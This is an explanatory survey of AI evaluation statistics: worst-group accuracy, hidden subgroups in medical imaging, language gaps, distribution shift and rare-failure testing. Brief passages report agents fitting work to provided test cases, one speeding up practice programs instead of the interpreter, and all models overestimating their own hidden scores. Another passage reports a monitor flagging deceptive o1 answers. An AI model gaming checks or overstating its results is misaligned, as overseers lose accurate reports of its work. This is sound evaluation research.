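A cruder method achieved much of this gain. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) threw away training data until every group was as small as the smallest. On Waterbirds, this leaves 224 of the 4,795 images, though the network had already been trained on a large collection of other photographs. Over four tasks (the same three plus one on toxic comments), worst-group accuracy averaged 78.8%, compared with 73.5% for ordinary training and 80.5% for group DRO, whose lead over this method came entirely from MultiNLI.

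Ordinary training also did far better than in the 2019 experiments, with worst-group accuracies of 85.5% on Waterbirds and 79.7% on CelebA. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and kept the model with the best worst-group accuracy on a separate validation set. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method, while the gap between the best and worst training methods was only 11 points. So measuring worst-group accuracy when choosing a model seems to matter at least as much as training to improve it.

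In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained more than 10,000 models with 20 methods on 12 datasets. They studied four kinds of mismatch between training and use: misleading cues, rare attributes, rare classes, and attributes missing from the training data. The methods improved results for some of these but not for others. They also found that higher worst-group accuracy can come with lower scores on other measures, such as worst-case precision. A developer without group labels could choose models surprisingly well by their accuracy on the worst class, which requires only class labels.

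Accuracy can also fall below the measured worst-group accuracy, because the cases within a group may change. Konti and colleagues object that group DRO assumes the training data represent each group accurately. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tests this by changing the mix of cases inside the smallest group. On the original CelebA test, one earlier method had slightly better worst-group accuracy than the paper's own method, but its accuracy dropped by about 35% after the change.

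### Groups that nobody labelled

All of this assumes that someone has listed the groups. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, use the term hidden stratification for data that contain unrecognized subsets on which a model may do badly. A label such as "lung cancer", for instance, covers several kinds of tumor that look quite different. They found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets, and they tried three ways of finding such subsets:

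- In schema completion, experts list the subsets in advance and label the test cases accordingly. This can't reveal a subset that the experts didn't think of.
- In error auditing, an expert looks through the model's mistakes for a pattern. This needs no list, but the expert may overlook a rare subset.
- In algorithmic measurement, a program sorts cases into clusters with similar features and compares their error rates. It works only if those features separate the subsets that matter.

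One model detected 98.1% of hip fractures. The first method showed that it detected only 90.0% of the subtle ones, although the test included just 38 of these.

A radiologist reviewed the mistakes of a model that detects pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in chest X-rays, and found that the missed cases often had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The model's area under the ROC curve was 0.87 overall, but it was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. About 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test had a drain. The model therefore performed much worse on untreated patients, who were the ones in danger, than on patients whose doctors had already found and treated the problem.

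Clustering would have pointed to the same weakness, since 17% of the cases in the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. But it failed to separate the known subsets in a set of bone X-rays.

In 2026, several research teams developed the third method further, partly because hospitals often lack the records needed for the first. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, cite a review that found that fewer than 4% of AI medical devices approved in the United States provided information on race or ethnicity, and fewer than 19% on age groups. They trained a model to detect enlarged hearts and tested it on 22,281 chest X-rays. Its accuracy ranged from 80% to about 94% across groups defined by patient and image records, such as age, sex or the angle of the X-ray, but from 61% to 92% across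 15 groups that a clustering program found.

Part of that wider range comes from the method, because the clustering program used the model's own predictions as well as features of the images. The 61% group consists of images that the model nearly always called positive. The model's accuracy on them is the share that did show an enlarged heart, and any imperfect classifier has such a group.

A more useful discovery was a group made up largely of men with a high body mass index. The model's accuracy on this group was 89%, slightly above its overall 87%, but it detected only 10% of the enlarged hearts (its sensitivity). The condition was uncommon in the group, so the model was usually right even though it called nearly everyone healthy. This failure would have shown up in worst-group sensitivity but not in worst-group accuracy.

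In *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) grouped X-rays into clusters by how much of each image was fine detail and how much was broad shapes, which can depend on the equipment. They didn't use patient records or the model's predictions to form the clusters. For detecting fluid around the lungs in one hospital's images, the area under the ROC curve was between 0.82 and 0.86 for every group defined by age, sex or viewing angle, but 0.645 for the worst cluster. They picked that cluster because it had the lowest score, so chance may account for some of the drop. But when they compared their clusters with random ones of the same sizes and the same mix of positive and negative cases, the real clusters consistently differed more in performance.

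A cluster may be hard for a doctor to interpret. In *Beyond Metadata*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) instead trained programs to estimate familiar traits from the image, such as the patient's age band or the quality of the picture, and used a small labelled set to correct the estimates. Supplying these traits to five existing training methods on three kinds of medical image raised worst-group accuracy in 14 of 15 comparisons. The largest gap was between age bands in photographs of the retina, at 18 points, and between parts of the body in photographs of skin, at 50 points.

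### Language, dialect and patients' own words

Strong models can have similar average scores in different languages. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) gave four leading models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same 433 engineering questions in Persian and English. Their English scores ranged from 0.2 points below their Persian scores to 2.5 points above. Yet each model answered between 13.6% and 19.6% of the questions correctly in only one of the two languages.

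Gaps are much larger for languages with little text to learn from. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) sends text through a sequence of languages and back, then scores what returns. Gemini 3 Flash scored 91.0 on sequences of widely used languages and 75.4 on African and South American ones. The next-best model on the second kind scored 43.7. In *M-GATE* (2026), another translation test, Claude Fable 5's scores on difficult passages ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 depending on the language. It did better than GPT-5 overall, but GPT-5 was 0.05 ahead in two of the languages, so a firm working in one of those should ignore the overall ranking. (Comparisons between languages are less secure than comparisons between models, because the same score may not mean the same quality in every language.)

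Models can also score lower on questions written in a dialect, though published figures can exaggerate the loss. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) reports losses of 7 to 20 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, for questions in Singaporean or African American English. These figures cover only questions that the model had answered correctly in standard English. Any rewording turns some right answers into wrong ones and some wrong answers into right ones, and the figures count only the first kind of change. Suppose a model scores 85% in each of two languages, with 8% of the questions answered correctly only in the first and another 8% only in the second. Among the questions it answers correctly in the first language, it would seem to lose 9 points in the second, though it is equally good at both. The study also found losses over all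 the questions, but they were smaller, and it tested small models that are now old.

Medical exam questions usually describe patients in a doctor's words. In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) had a language model retell 1,000 exam cases in three voices: a clinician's, a patient's with details about money and work, and a patient's with details about family and tradition. Twelve open models averaged 63.5% on the clinician's version, and 54.6% and 53.1% on the two patient versions. In one case, the patient said, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there", and most of the models then chose a form of dementia known for causing hallucinations.

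The retellings in patients' voices were more than twice as long as the clinical ones, and a model wrote them, so real patients might fare better or worse. The models tested were fairly small, with at most 24 billion parameters. Still, the average score on a test that contains only clinical descriptions can't show how well a model handles patients' own accounts.

This experiment also shows why narrowing the gap between groups is a poor goal. Telling the models to ignore the patient's voice narrowed the gap by 14%, but only because accuracy on the clinical version fell. Having a model first rewrite the patient's account as a clinical description halved the gap and raised accuracy on the patients' versions by 3.9 points. Both changes look like improvements when judged by the gap, but only the second does when judged by worst-group accuracy.

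Other differences are hard to tell from chance. *EarlyDx* (2026), a test of diagnosis from emergency records, found roughly equal performance across race, sex and language. Its own model's scores differed by up to 0.067 between racial groups, about as much as sampling noise would produce. Performance fell steadily with age, from 0.802 to 0.718. *ClinicalBench* (2026) had at most 26 patients in any demographic group and warns against drawing conclusions from the group results.

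### Why the worst score is usually too low

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time in each of 20 groups, and a test has 50 cases from each. By chance, some groups will score above 90% and some below. The expected lowest score is about 81.5%, and in about two tests out of five, it will be 80% or less. A reader who sees only the lowest score will think the model is less accurate for one group, even though its accuracy is the same for all 20.

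Choosing the minimum causes the bias. Each group's score is right on average, but the lowest of 20 scores is usually too low by chance. The bias is larger when there are more groups or the groups are smaller. Chance also makes it hard to identify a group that really is worse. If one of the 20 groups had a true accuracy of 80%, it would have the lowest score outright only about 53% of the time.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that common measures of disparity, including the difference between the best and worst groups, overstate the true differences for this reason. For one measure, the variance of the scores between groups, the excess has a simple form:

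expected variance of the scores = true variance between groups + average sampling variance

In the example, the true variance is zero, but the sampling variance is 0.9 × 0.1 / 50 = 0.0018, so the groups' scores will typically lie about 4 points from 90%. Lum and colleagues correct for this by subtracting an estimate of the sampling variance. For a real model that predicts income from census data, the usual method showed clear differences between racial groups and between age groups in how many high earners the model detected. After the correction, the data were consistent with no difference.

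The objection doesn't apply to the results on misleading cues, because those tests had four or six groups, and gaps of 17 to 54 points between the average and the worst group are far too large to be noise. It is a much stronger objection to audits that divide a small test by race, age and sex at once.

### Remedies for small groups

The simplest remedy is more data. With 20 groups that all have a true accuracy of 90%, the expected lowest score depends on the size of the groups:

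| Cases per group | Expected lowest score |
|---|---|
| 50 | 81.5% |
| 500 | 87.4% |
| 5,000 | 89.2% |

An evaluator can collect extra cases from a small group without enlarging the rest of the test. If the group makes up 2% of users, a random sample would need 25,000 cases to include 500 from it. Collecting those 500 deliberately takes much less work, and the evaluator can then count the group's score as 2% of the average.

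When more data aren't available, shrinkage moves each group's score toward the overall score, and moves it further the noisier it is. In a simple version, if σ² is the sampling variance of the group's score and τ² is the true variance between groups, then:

estimate = overall score + (τ² / (τ² + σ²)) × (group score − overall score)

If groups' true accuracies typically differ from the overall 90% by 3 points, a group of 50 that scores 82% has an estimated true accuracy of 87.3%. For a group of 500 with the same score, the estimate is 83.3%, because its low score is much less likely to be due to chance.

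Clinical trials face the same problem when a drug seems not to work in one kind of patient. In a simulation in *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026), the usual estimate made the worst-looking group's hazard ratio, a measure of risk, about a third too high. Its 95% intervals contained the true value only 81% of the time. In just 51% of runs, it picked out the group in which the drug really failed, compared with 65% for one of the shrinkage methods. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) applies a related idea to AI systems, using patterns across all the groups to estimate performance in each. The estimates can be reliable even for groups of fewer than 25 cases.

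Shrinkage helps avoid false alarms, but it is risky to rely on it to declare a small group safe. If a model's true accuracy in a group of 50 is only 60%, the formula above would typically estimate about 80%, which might be high enough that nobody investigates.

Simultaneous intervals are widened to account for the number of groups being compared. With 20 independent 95% intervals, the chance that at least one misses its true value is 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of groups, so each of the 20 intervals must be calculated at the 99.75% level. For example, suppose a model's true accuracy on a group is 90%, but it gets only 40 of the 50 sampled cases right. An ordinary 95% interval, calculated by Wilson's method, runs from 67% to 89% and misses the true value. The corrected interval runs from 59% to 92% and includes it. Bissoto and colleagues applied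 this correction to their significance tests, and 11 of their 15 discovered groups still differed from the remaining images in accuracy.

Singh and colleagues also measured how large a gap chance would produce. They shuffled the voice labels within each question many times and recalculated the gap between the clinical voice and the worse of the other two. The shuffled gap exceeded 2.7 points only 5% of the time, while the smallest actual gap for any of the twelve models was 6.9 points.

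### Which groups should count

No statistical method can determine which groups to compare. Worst-group accuracy equals the average if all cases are in one group, and drops to zero with a single mistake if every case is its own group.

Most evaluators set a minimum group size to reduce noise, but this can exclude the people an audit is meant to protect. Evaluators often drop very small groups or merge them into an "other" category, which may combine people for whom the model works well with people for whom it doesn't. Lum and colleagues warn that dropping small groups may further marginalize the people in them.

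Researchers also disagree about whether to start from social categories or from the model's errors. Bissoto and colleagues argue that dividing chest X-rays by sex may be of limited value, because differences between men and women often come from other things, such as tubes and lines visible in the image. This is a better reason to look for tubes when repairing the model than to stop reporting results by sex, since a woman whose disease the model misses is no better off if a tube explains the error. Clusters can expose large failures that no category covers, but a hospital can't easily warn patients that they belong to one. An evaluator who can't settle on a list of groups could use conditional value at risk (CVaR), which doesn't require one.

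Finally, the group with the lowest score may not be the one that matters most. In Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' bone X-rays, the lowest area under the ROC curve was 0.76, for degenerative joint disease. They considered this unlikely to matter clinically, because the disease is rarely an unexpected finding and rarely causes rapid complications. The area was about as low, at 0.77, for collapsed lungs without a drain, and a collapsed lung can kill if left untreated.

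## Whether a better average carries over to new settings

Buyers seldom have test results for their own cases. A hospital may know only how well a model reads other hospitals' X-rays, and has to guess from that how well the model will read the hospital's own. The best argument for relying on averages is that such guesses are often accurate.

### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, mostly to recognize what is in a picture. They tested each model on fresh examples from the source of its training data and on examples from a different source, then plotted the second accuracy against the first. For most pairs of datasets, the models fell close to a straight line. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the second accuracy that the line accounts for.

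| Training data | New setting | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | A new set of similar photographs | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | A new set of similar photographs | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, models already trained on ImageNet | Cameras in other places | 66 | 0.881 |
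| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in other places | 63 | 0.536 |

The models ranged from simple methods, such as copying the label of the most similar training picture, to large neural networks. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it. The satellite result is especially relevant because Miller and colleagues scored those models by their accuracy in the worst-performing region of the world.

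The line preserves the order of the models, but their accuracy was usually lower in the new setting, and a buyer needs some evidence from that setting to know how much lower. *Agreement-on-the-Line* describes a way to get this evidence from unlabelled cases. Wherever accuracy follows a line, so does the rate at which two models agree with each other, and a buyer can measure that rate without knowing the correct answers.

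### Why a shared ability produces a line

Suppose a model answers a question correctly whenever its ability a exceeds the question's difficulty, and the difficulties on a test follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s. The model's accuracy is then Φ((a − m)/s), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. Undoing Φ leaves (a − m)/s, which is a straight-line function of ability. If the same ability decides the results of a second test, then:

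Φ⁻¹(accuracy on test 2) = (s₁/s₂) × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on test 1) + (m₁ − m₂)/s₂

Miller and colleagues drew their charts on this scale, which statisticians call the probit scale. If the second test is half a standard deviation harder and has the same spread, models that score 80%, 90% and 95% on the first test score 63%, 78% and 87% on the second, so they stay in the same order.

Their own theory is about classifiers that separate two clouds of points in a space with many dimensions. A classifier's ability is how closely its direction matches the direction from one cloud to the other. In the new setting, both clouds shift, partly in a random direction. In many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the direction of any classifier trained without knowledge of it, so this part of the shift hardly affects the results, and the classifier's original ability still determines them.

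The theory also predicts exceptions, for instance when the pattern of variation in the data changes. When Miller and colleagues added ordinary random noise to the small photographs, R² was only 0.44, but it was 0.93 when the noise varied in the same pattern as the photographs. They found no precise line for images of breast tissue. Models that were 95% accurate on slides from familiar hospitals were anywhere from about 50% (no better than guessing) to 95% accurate on slides from a new hospital, so the first score was almost no help in predicting the second.

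### When the line bends or reverses

A model can also do well on familiar data by using a shortcut that fails elsewhere. Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, trained 500 models on each of six datasets. In one of these, most of the cats were indoors and most of the dogs outdoors, so a model could get most pictures right by looking at the background. Typically, a majority group supplied 90% of the training examples and a minority group 10%, while the two were equally common in the new setting. If M and m are a model's accuracies on the majority and the minority, then:

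- accuracy on familiar data = 0.9M + 0.1m
- accuracy in the new setting = 0.5M + 0.5m

Liang and colleagues plotted models' accuracy on the minority against their accuracy on the majority and found a curve they call a "moon shape". In some ranges, models that did better on the majority did consistently worse on the minority. Suppose the majority makes up 90% of the familiar data and 50% of the data in the new setting. A model that gets 85% of the majority and 70% of the minority right scores 83.5% on the familiar data and 77.5% in the new setting. A model that gets 95% and 50% right scores higher on the familiar data, at 90.5%, but lower in the new setting, at 72.5%. With these proportions, the two scores move in opposite directions whenever accuracy on the minority falls by between one and nine points for every point gained on the majority.

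The curves were mild when the training data contained no misleading cues. A straight line on the probit scale is slightly curved on an ordinary scale, so a mild curve is compatible with a single shared ability, but a fall in minority accuracy as majority accuracy rises is not. Liang and colleagues also found that forecasts based on agreement between models were systematically too high when the training data contained misleading cues, presumably because models that use the same shortcut give the same wrong answers.

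Across models, the relation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data can be negative. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained more than 400 models to identify objects in satellite images. They used a dataset that other researchers had designed so that the region of the world was a misleading clue to the object, and they corrupted each label with probability one half. Among models that memorized all these labels, including the wrong ones, those with higher accuracy on familiar data had lower accuracy on the new images. With clean labels, the relation was positive despite the misleading clue. It was also positive, but weaker, when models trained on noisy labels didn't memorize all of them, for instance because training stopped early.

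To memorize a wrong label, a model has to rely on details that happen to set that example apart. Relying on them does little harm on familiar data, but they may change in a new setting. Suppose a model gives a case a score of 2, where any score above 0 means yes. In the new setting, each irrelevant detail the model uses lowers the score by 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, independently of the others. The answer flips to no 7% of the time if the model uses one such detail, 50% of the time if it uses four, and 83% of the time if it uses ten.

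More data can make this worse, because a larger dataset contains more wrong labels to memorize. In simulations by Sanyal and colleagues, adding noisy data raised accuracy on familiar cases and lowered it on unfamiliar ones. However, the satellite experiment used an extreme rate of corruption, so it is stronger evidence that a reversal can happen than that reversals are common.

### Opposite trends inside a positive line

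Even when models' accuracy on new data correlates strongly with their accuracy on familiar data, there can also be a large set of new cases on which better models do worse. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a program for finding such sets. Given a record of which models classified which examples correctly, the program searches for a subset of a chosen size on which accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with accuracy on familiar data.

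In the most striking case, 1,800 models classified chest X-rays as normal or abnormal. The correlation between their accuracy on familiar data and their accuracy on images from a new hospital system was 0.86 across all 71,433 new images, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 of them (77%).

The negative correlation is probably not due to chance. A program that searches for one will often find it by chance in a small set, but this set is very large, and the correlation was also negative for models that the program hadn't used in its search. The correlation stayed positive in random subsets and was near zero in subsets of the most frequently misclassified images, so the program was finding something other than difficult images.

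But a correlation gives the direction of a trend, not its size, so the losses could be small for each patient. If a better model loses 1 point on the selected 77% of images, a gain of 3.4 points on the other 23% is enough to raise the overall score. The losses would also be hard to predict, because the selected images looked much like the rest. For example, 68% of them showed a condition in the category "Pleural Other", which concerns the lining of the lungs, compared with 61% of all the images.

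The subset with a negative correlation made up about half of the test on a set of online comments, but only 6% on a set of sketches. Vision-language models, which connect pictures with text and had no specific training for these tasks, still had positive correlations of 0.62 to 1.00 on the selected examples. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against treating this as proof of robustness, since those models may already have seen the public test images. In the published abstract, they conclude only that the positive line "can be an artifact" of pooling different cases, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

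In related work described in Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), Salaudeen and Sanmi Koyejo recommend using benchmarks that don't show accuracy on the line to test whether a model would resist a misleading cue, such as the chest drains in X-rays of collapsed lungs. Benchmarks that do show it can't test this, because models that exploit every correlation in their training data do well on them.

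### Equal scores from different models

Two models can have the same average score and still perform differently in a new setting, even if the same process produced both. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many different models with equally good test scores.

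Two forecasts of an epidemic can fit the early data equally well but predict very different peaks. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is how fast the disease spreads and D is how many days a person stays infectious. Forecasters can estimate this difference from early data, but not β and D separately. The rate is 0.2 a day both with β = 0.3 and D = 10 and with β = 0.7 and D = 2. At the peak, the first forecast has 30% of the population infected at once and the second has 4.5%.

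D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same effect in neural networks by training 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, that differed only in the random numbers used in training. They also produced 30 copies of a larger model, BiT, that differed only in the random numbers used in the last stage of training. The table gives mean accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

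| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Objects in unusual settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The scores of the ResNet-50 copies varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated photographs as on ordinary ones. Their scores on ordinary photographs were almost no help in predicting which copies would do best on pixelated ones.

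This is consistent with the straight lines that Miller and colleagues found. Their models differed widely in accuracy, while these copies were practically equal, so a line could reflect hardly any difference in ability between them. In the table, BiT scored 10 points higher than ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs and did far better on every harder test, but a difference of 0.1 points between two copies didn't indicate which would do better on the harder tests.

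D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in medical models. They built 1,000 versions of a genetic score that predicts pressure inside the eye, each using a different selection of closely related genetic markers. All the versions did about equally well on British people, but their results varied much more on people from other backgrounds. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.135, so picking the version that did best on British people would have been almost the same as picking at random for everyone else.

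### The mix of tasks

A model's average score will change when the mix of tasks changes, even if the model performs as well on each kind of task as it did in testing. Gans (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, argues that this effect is predictable, with a model doing worse in use than on a benchmark exactly when an organization relies most on the tasks the model handles worst.

To derive this, let L_i be the model's loss on task i, such as its error rate. Let u_i be the task's share of the organization's work, and suppose the benchmark gives each of n tasks the same weight, 1/n. Then:

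deployment loss − benchmark loss = Σ (u_i − 1/n) L_i

The terms (u_i − 1/n) add up to zero, so subtracting the mean loss L̄ from every L_i changes nothing:

deployment loss − benchmark loss = Σ (u_i − 1/n)(L_i − L̄) = n × covariance of u and L

Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together, so deployment loss is greater than benchmark loss exactly when usage and loss are positively related in this sense. (If the benchmark's weights b_i are unequal, the gap is the covariance of u_i/b_i and L_i, calculated with those weights.)

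Suppose a model has an error rate of 2% when summarizing documents, 8% when answering customers and 20% when reconciling accounts. A newer model lowers the rate to 1% for summaries and 2% for customer answers but raises it to 24% for reconciliation. A law firm and an accounting firm use these tasks in opposite proportions.

| | Summaries | Customers | Accounts | Old model's error rate | New model's error rate |
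|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark weights | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 10.0% | 9.0% |
| Law firm's work | 60% | 30% | 10% | 5.6% | 3.6% |
| Accounting firm's work | 10% | 30% | 60% | 14.6% | 15.1% |

For the accounting firm and the old model, the covariance is 1.53 percentage points. Three times that is the 4.6-point gap between the benchmark's 10.0% error rate and the firm's 14.6%. The new model is better on the benchmark but worse for this firm. A firm's error rate can exceed the benchmark's even when its most common task has a below-average error rate. For example, a firm with a task mix of 20%, 45% and 35% would have an 11% error rate with the old model, compared with 10% on the benchmark.

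Gans therefore asks providers to publish results by task category, so that each organization can apply its own weights. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, similarly object that a plain average treats every test item as equally valuable. *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work* compares the tasks in agent benchmarks with US labor statistics and finds them a poor match even for the economy as a whole.

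A general improvement in a model can still help everyone. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* compares a model's knowledge to a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 meters, where longer spans are more dangerous. The average span is 5 meters, but someone crossing spends 80% of the distance on long spans, so the average span underfoot is 6.8 meters. Doubling the number of supports halves every span, which lowers the average underfoot to 3.4 meters. The long spans are still four times as long as the short ones, but every part of the crossing is safer. The accounting firm didn't benefit in this way because its new model improved on some tasks but got worse at the task the firm used it for most.

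### Agents that judge their own work

Reweighting by category assumes that a model does as well on an organization's own cases as on the benchmark's cases of the same kind. Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this assumption on current agents in *OWE-Bench*. They gave 14 models 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft or making a database faster, with 4 to 18 hours for each. The agents could develop their work on provided cases, and a grader then scored it on hidden ones. For 21 of the tasks, Cole and colleagues scored the finished work on both sets of cases with the same formula, from 0% for no improvement on the starting point to 100% for an estimate of the best attainable result.

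The models ranked in nearly the same order on the hidden cases as on the provided ones, with a rank correlation of 0.96, but their scores were 18 points lower. Cole and colleagues also had each model forecast its hidden scores from the logs of its runs. All 14 models' forecasts were too high, by 21 points on average. They predicted a drop of only 5.5 points between the provided and hidden cases.

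Each model attempted each task eight times, which made it possible to test whether the provided cases at least help in choosing between attempts. Picking the attempt with the best score on those cases raised the hidden score by 6.4 points over picking one at random. This was about half the gain from picking the attempt with the highest hidden score, but the share varied by field.

| Field | Drop from provided to hidden cases | Share of the possible gain recovered |
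|---|---|---|
| Physical engineering | 13 points | 71% |
| Machine learning | 15 points | 71% |
| Scientific computing | 22 points | 48% |
| Software engineering | 20 points | 34% |
| All 21 tasks | 18 points | 52% |

In software, one attempt in seven passed every check on the provided cases and then scored zero on the hidden ones. Some agents had fitted their work too closely to the provided cases. On a task to speed up a small version of Python, for example, GPT-6.1 Sol sped up the practice programs instead of the interpreter that runs them. Such fitting can also affect rankings. Gemini 4 Argon scored 35 points lower on the hidden cases than on the provided ones, so ranking the models by the provided cases would have moved it from eighth place to fifth.

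Cole and colleagues gave agents another hour on two tasks and told some of them to test every change against the provided cases. Those agents did no better than the others, probably because further checks on the same cases revealed little about new ones.

The benchmark includes only tasks that leading models found hard, so the drop may be different in routine work. The drop also depended on how the hidden cases differed from the provided ones. On nine tasks where both sets came from the same source, the average drop was 10.6 points, and on five of them the drop was at most 3.1 points.

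### When a higher average helps the weak cases

A high overall accuracy guarantees a minimum accuracy for any group that makes up a large enough share of the test. If the group's share is w and the overall accuracy is A, the group's accuracy is at least 1 − (1 − A)/w, because the group can't contain more errors than the whole test. With an overall accuracy of 97%, a group that makes up a tenth of the test must have an accuracy of at least 70%, but a group that makes up a fiftieth could have an accuracy of zero.

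Without such a guarantee, a higher average should help the weak cases if they require the same ability as the others and models can't improve on common cases through a shortcut that fails on rare ones. The difference in the average also has to be much larger than the differences between training runs. Even then, the weak cases may benefit less than the average suggests. For example, the reliability of AI agents has improved more slowly than their accuracy.

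A buyer can check whether a better average carries over to the weak cases by running several models with widely different averages on a few hundred of them. If accuracy on those cases rises steadily with the average, the next model with a clearly higher average will probably do better on them too. If accuracy stays flat or falls, the buyer should choose by the results on the weak cases, even if the chosen model has a lower average. Models trained to do well on their worst group often have lower averages.

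## Rare failures at the scale of real use

A few hundred test cases are enough to find a weakness that affects one answer in twenty, but not one that affects one answer in a million. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a one-in-a-million failure happens about 2,500 times a day, yet it lowers the average score by only 0.0001 percentage points.

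### What a clean test shows

Suppose a model fails with the same probability p on every use, independently of every other use. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is then (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean test would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

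After 1,000 trials with no observed failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. The true rate may be far lower, but 1,000 trials are too few to show that. If the grader overlooks half of all failures, the upper bound doubles to 6/n for n trials, or 0.6% here.

Lowering the bound on the failure rate to one in a million takes three million trials without a failure. A model that fails at exactly that rate has only a 5% chance of passing all three million, and a model ten times safer has a 74% chance. A model therefore has to be much safer than the target before a test is likely to show that it meets the target.

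Published safety tests are usually far smaller. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) mentions a test that found no cases of one kind of cheating in 2,800 runs, which puts the upper bound on its rate at about one in 930. It also mentions a 2024 test in which OpenAI ran its o1 model on 100,000 artificial prompts and a monitor flagged 0.17% of the answers as deceptive. Those roughly 170 flags are enough to place the rate of flags between about 0.14% and 0.20%, but a rarer failure would produce fewer flags and be much harder to measure.

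A Bayesian calculation is just as discouraging. If every failure rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally plausible before the test, then after n trials without a failure, the chance that the next m trials also have none is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 1,000 trials without a failure, the chance of getting through another 1,001 without one is 50%, and the chance of getting through another million is about 0.1%.

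### The limits of testing

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. A common target for flight-control systems is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Showing this by testing would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years on 1,000 computers. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli conclude that no statistical method can measure the reliability of such software with a feasible amount of testing. They also find that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the falling rate of failures as programmers fix faults, still require too much testing.

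Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, distinguish building a very reliable system from showing that it is very reliable. They argue that showing it is more often beyond the state of the art. Some software may well be reliable enough for an aircraft even though nobody can prove that by running it.

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation did the same arithmetic for self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars were no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. The company would have replaced the software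 many times before the test ended.

Language models are easier to test than cars in one respect, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once and a short answer takes seconds. This makes three million short answers practical, but three million agent tasks of eight hours each would take about 2,700 years of total running time, and someone would have to check the results. To show that a service with 2.5 billion messages a day fails less than once a day, a developer would need 7.5 billion trials without a failure, equal to three days of messages.

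### Asking the same question many times

Most safety tests ask each question once or a few times. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) borrows a method from electronics, where engineers run parts hot or at high voltage so that weaknesses appear sooner. For a language model, the stress is repetition and a higher temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses its words. Broadwater first put about 90 safety questions to several models three times each at temperature 0, close to normal practice, then repeated the same questions many more times at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 0.8. Models with similar scores on the short test had substantially different failure rates on the long one.

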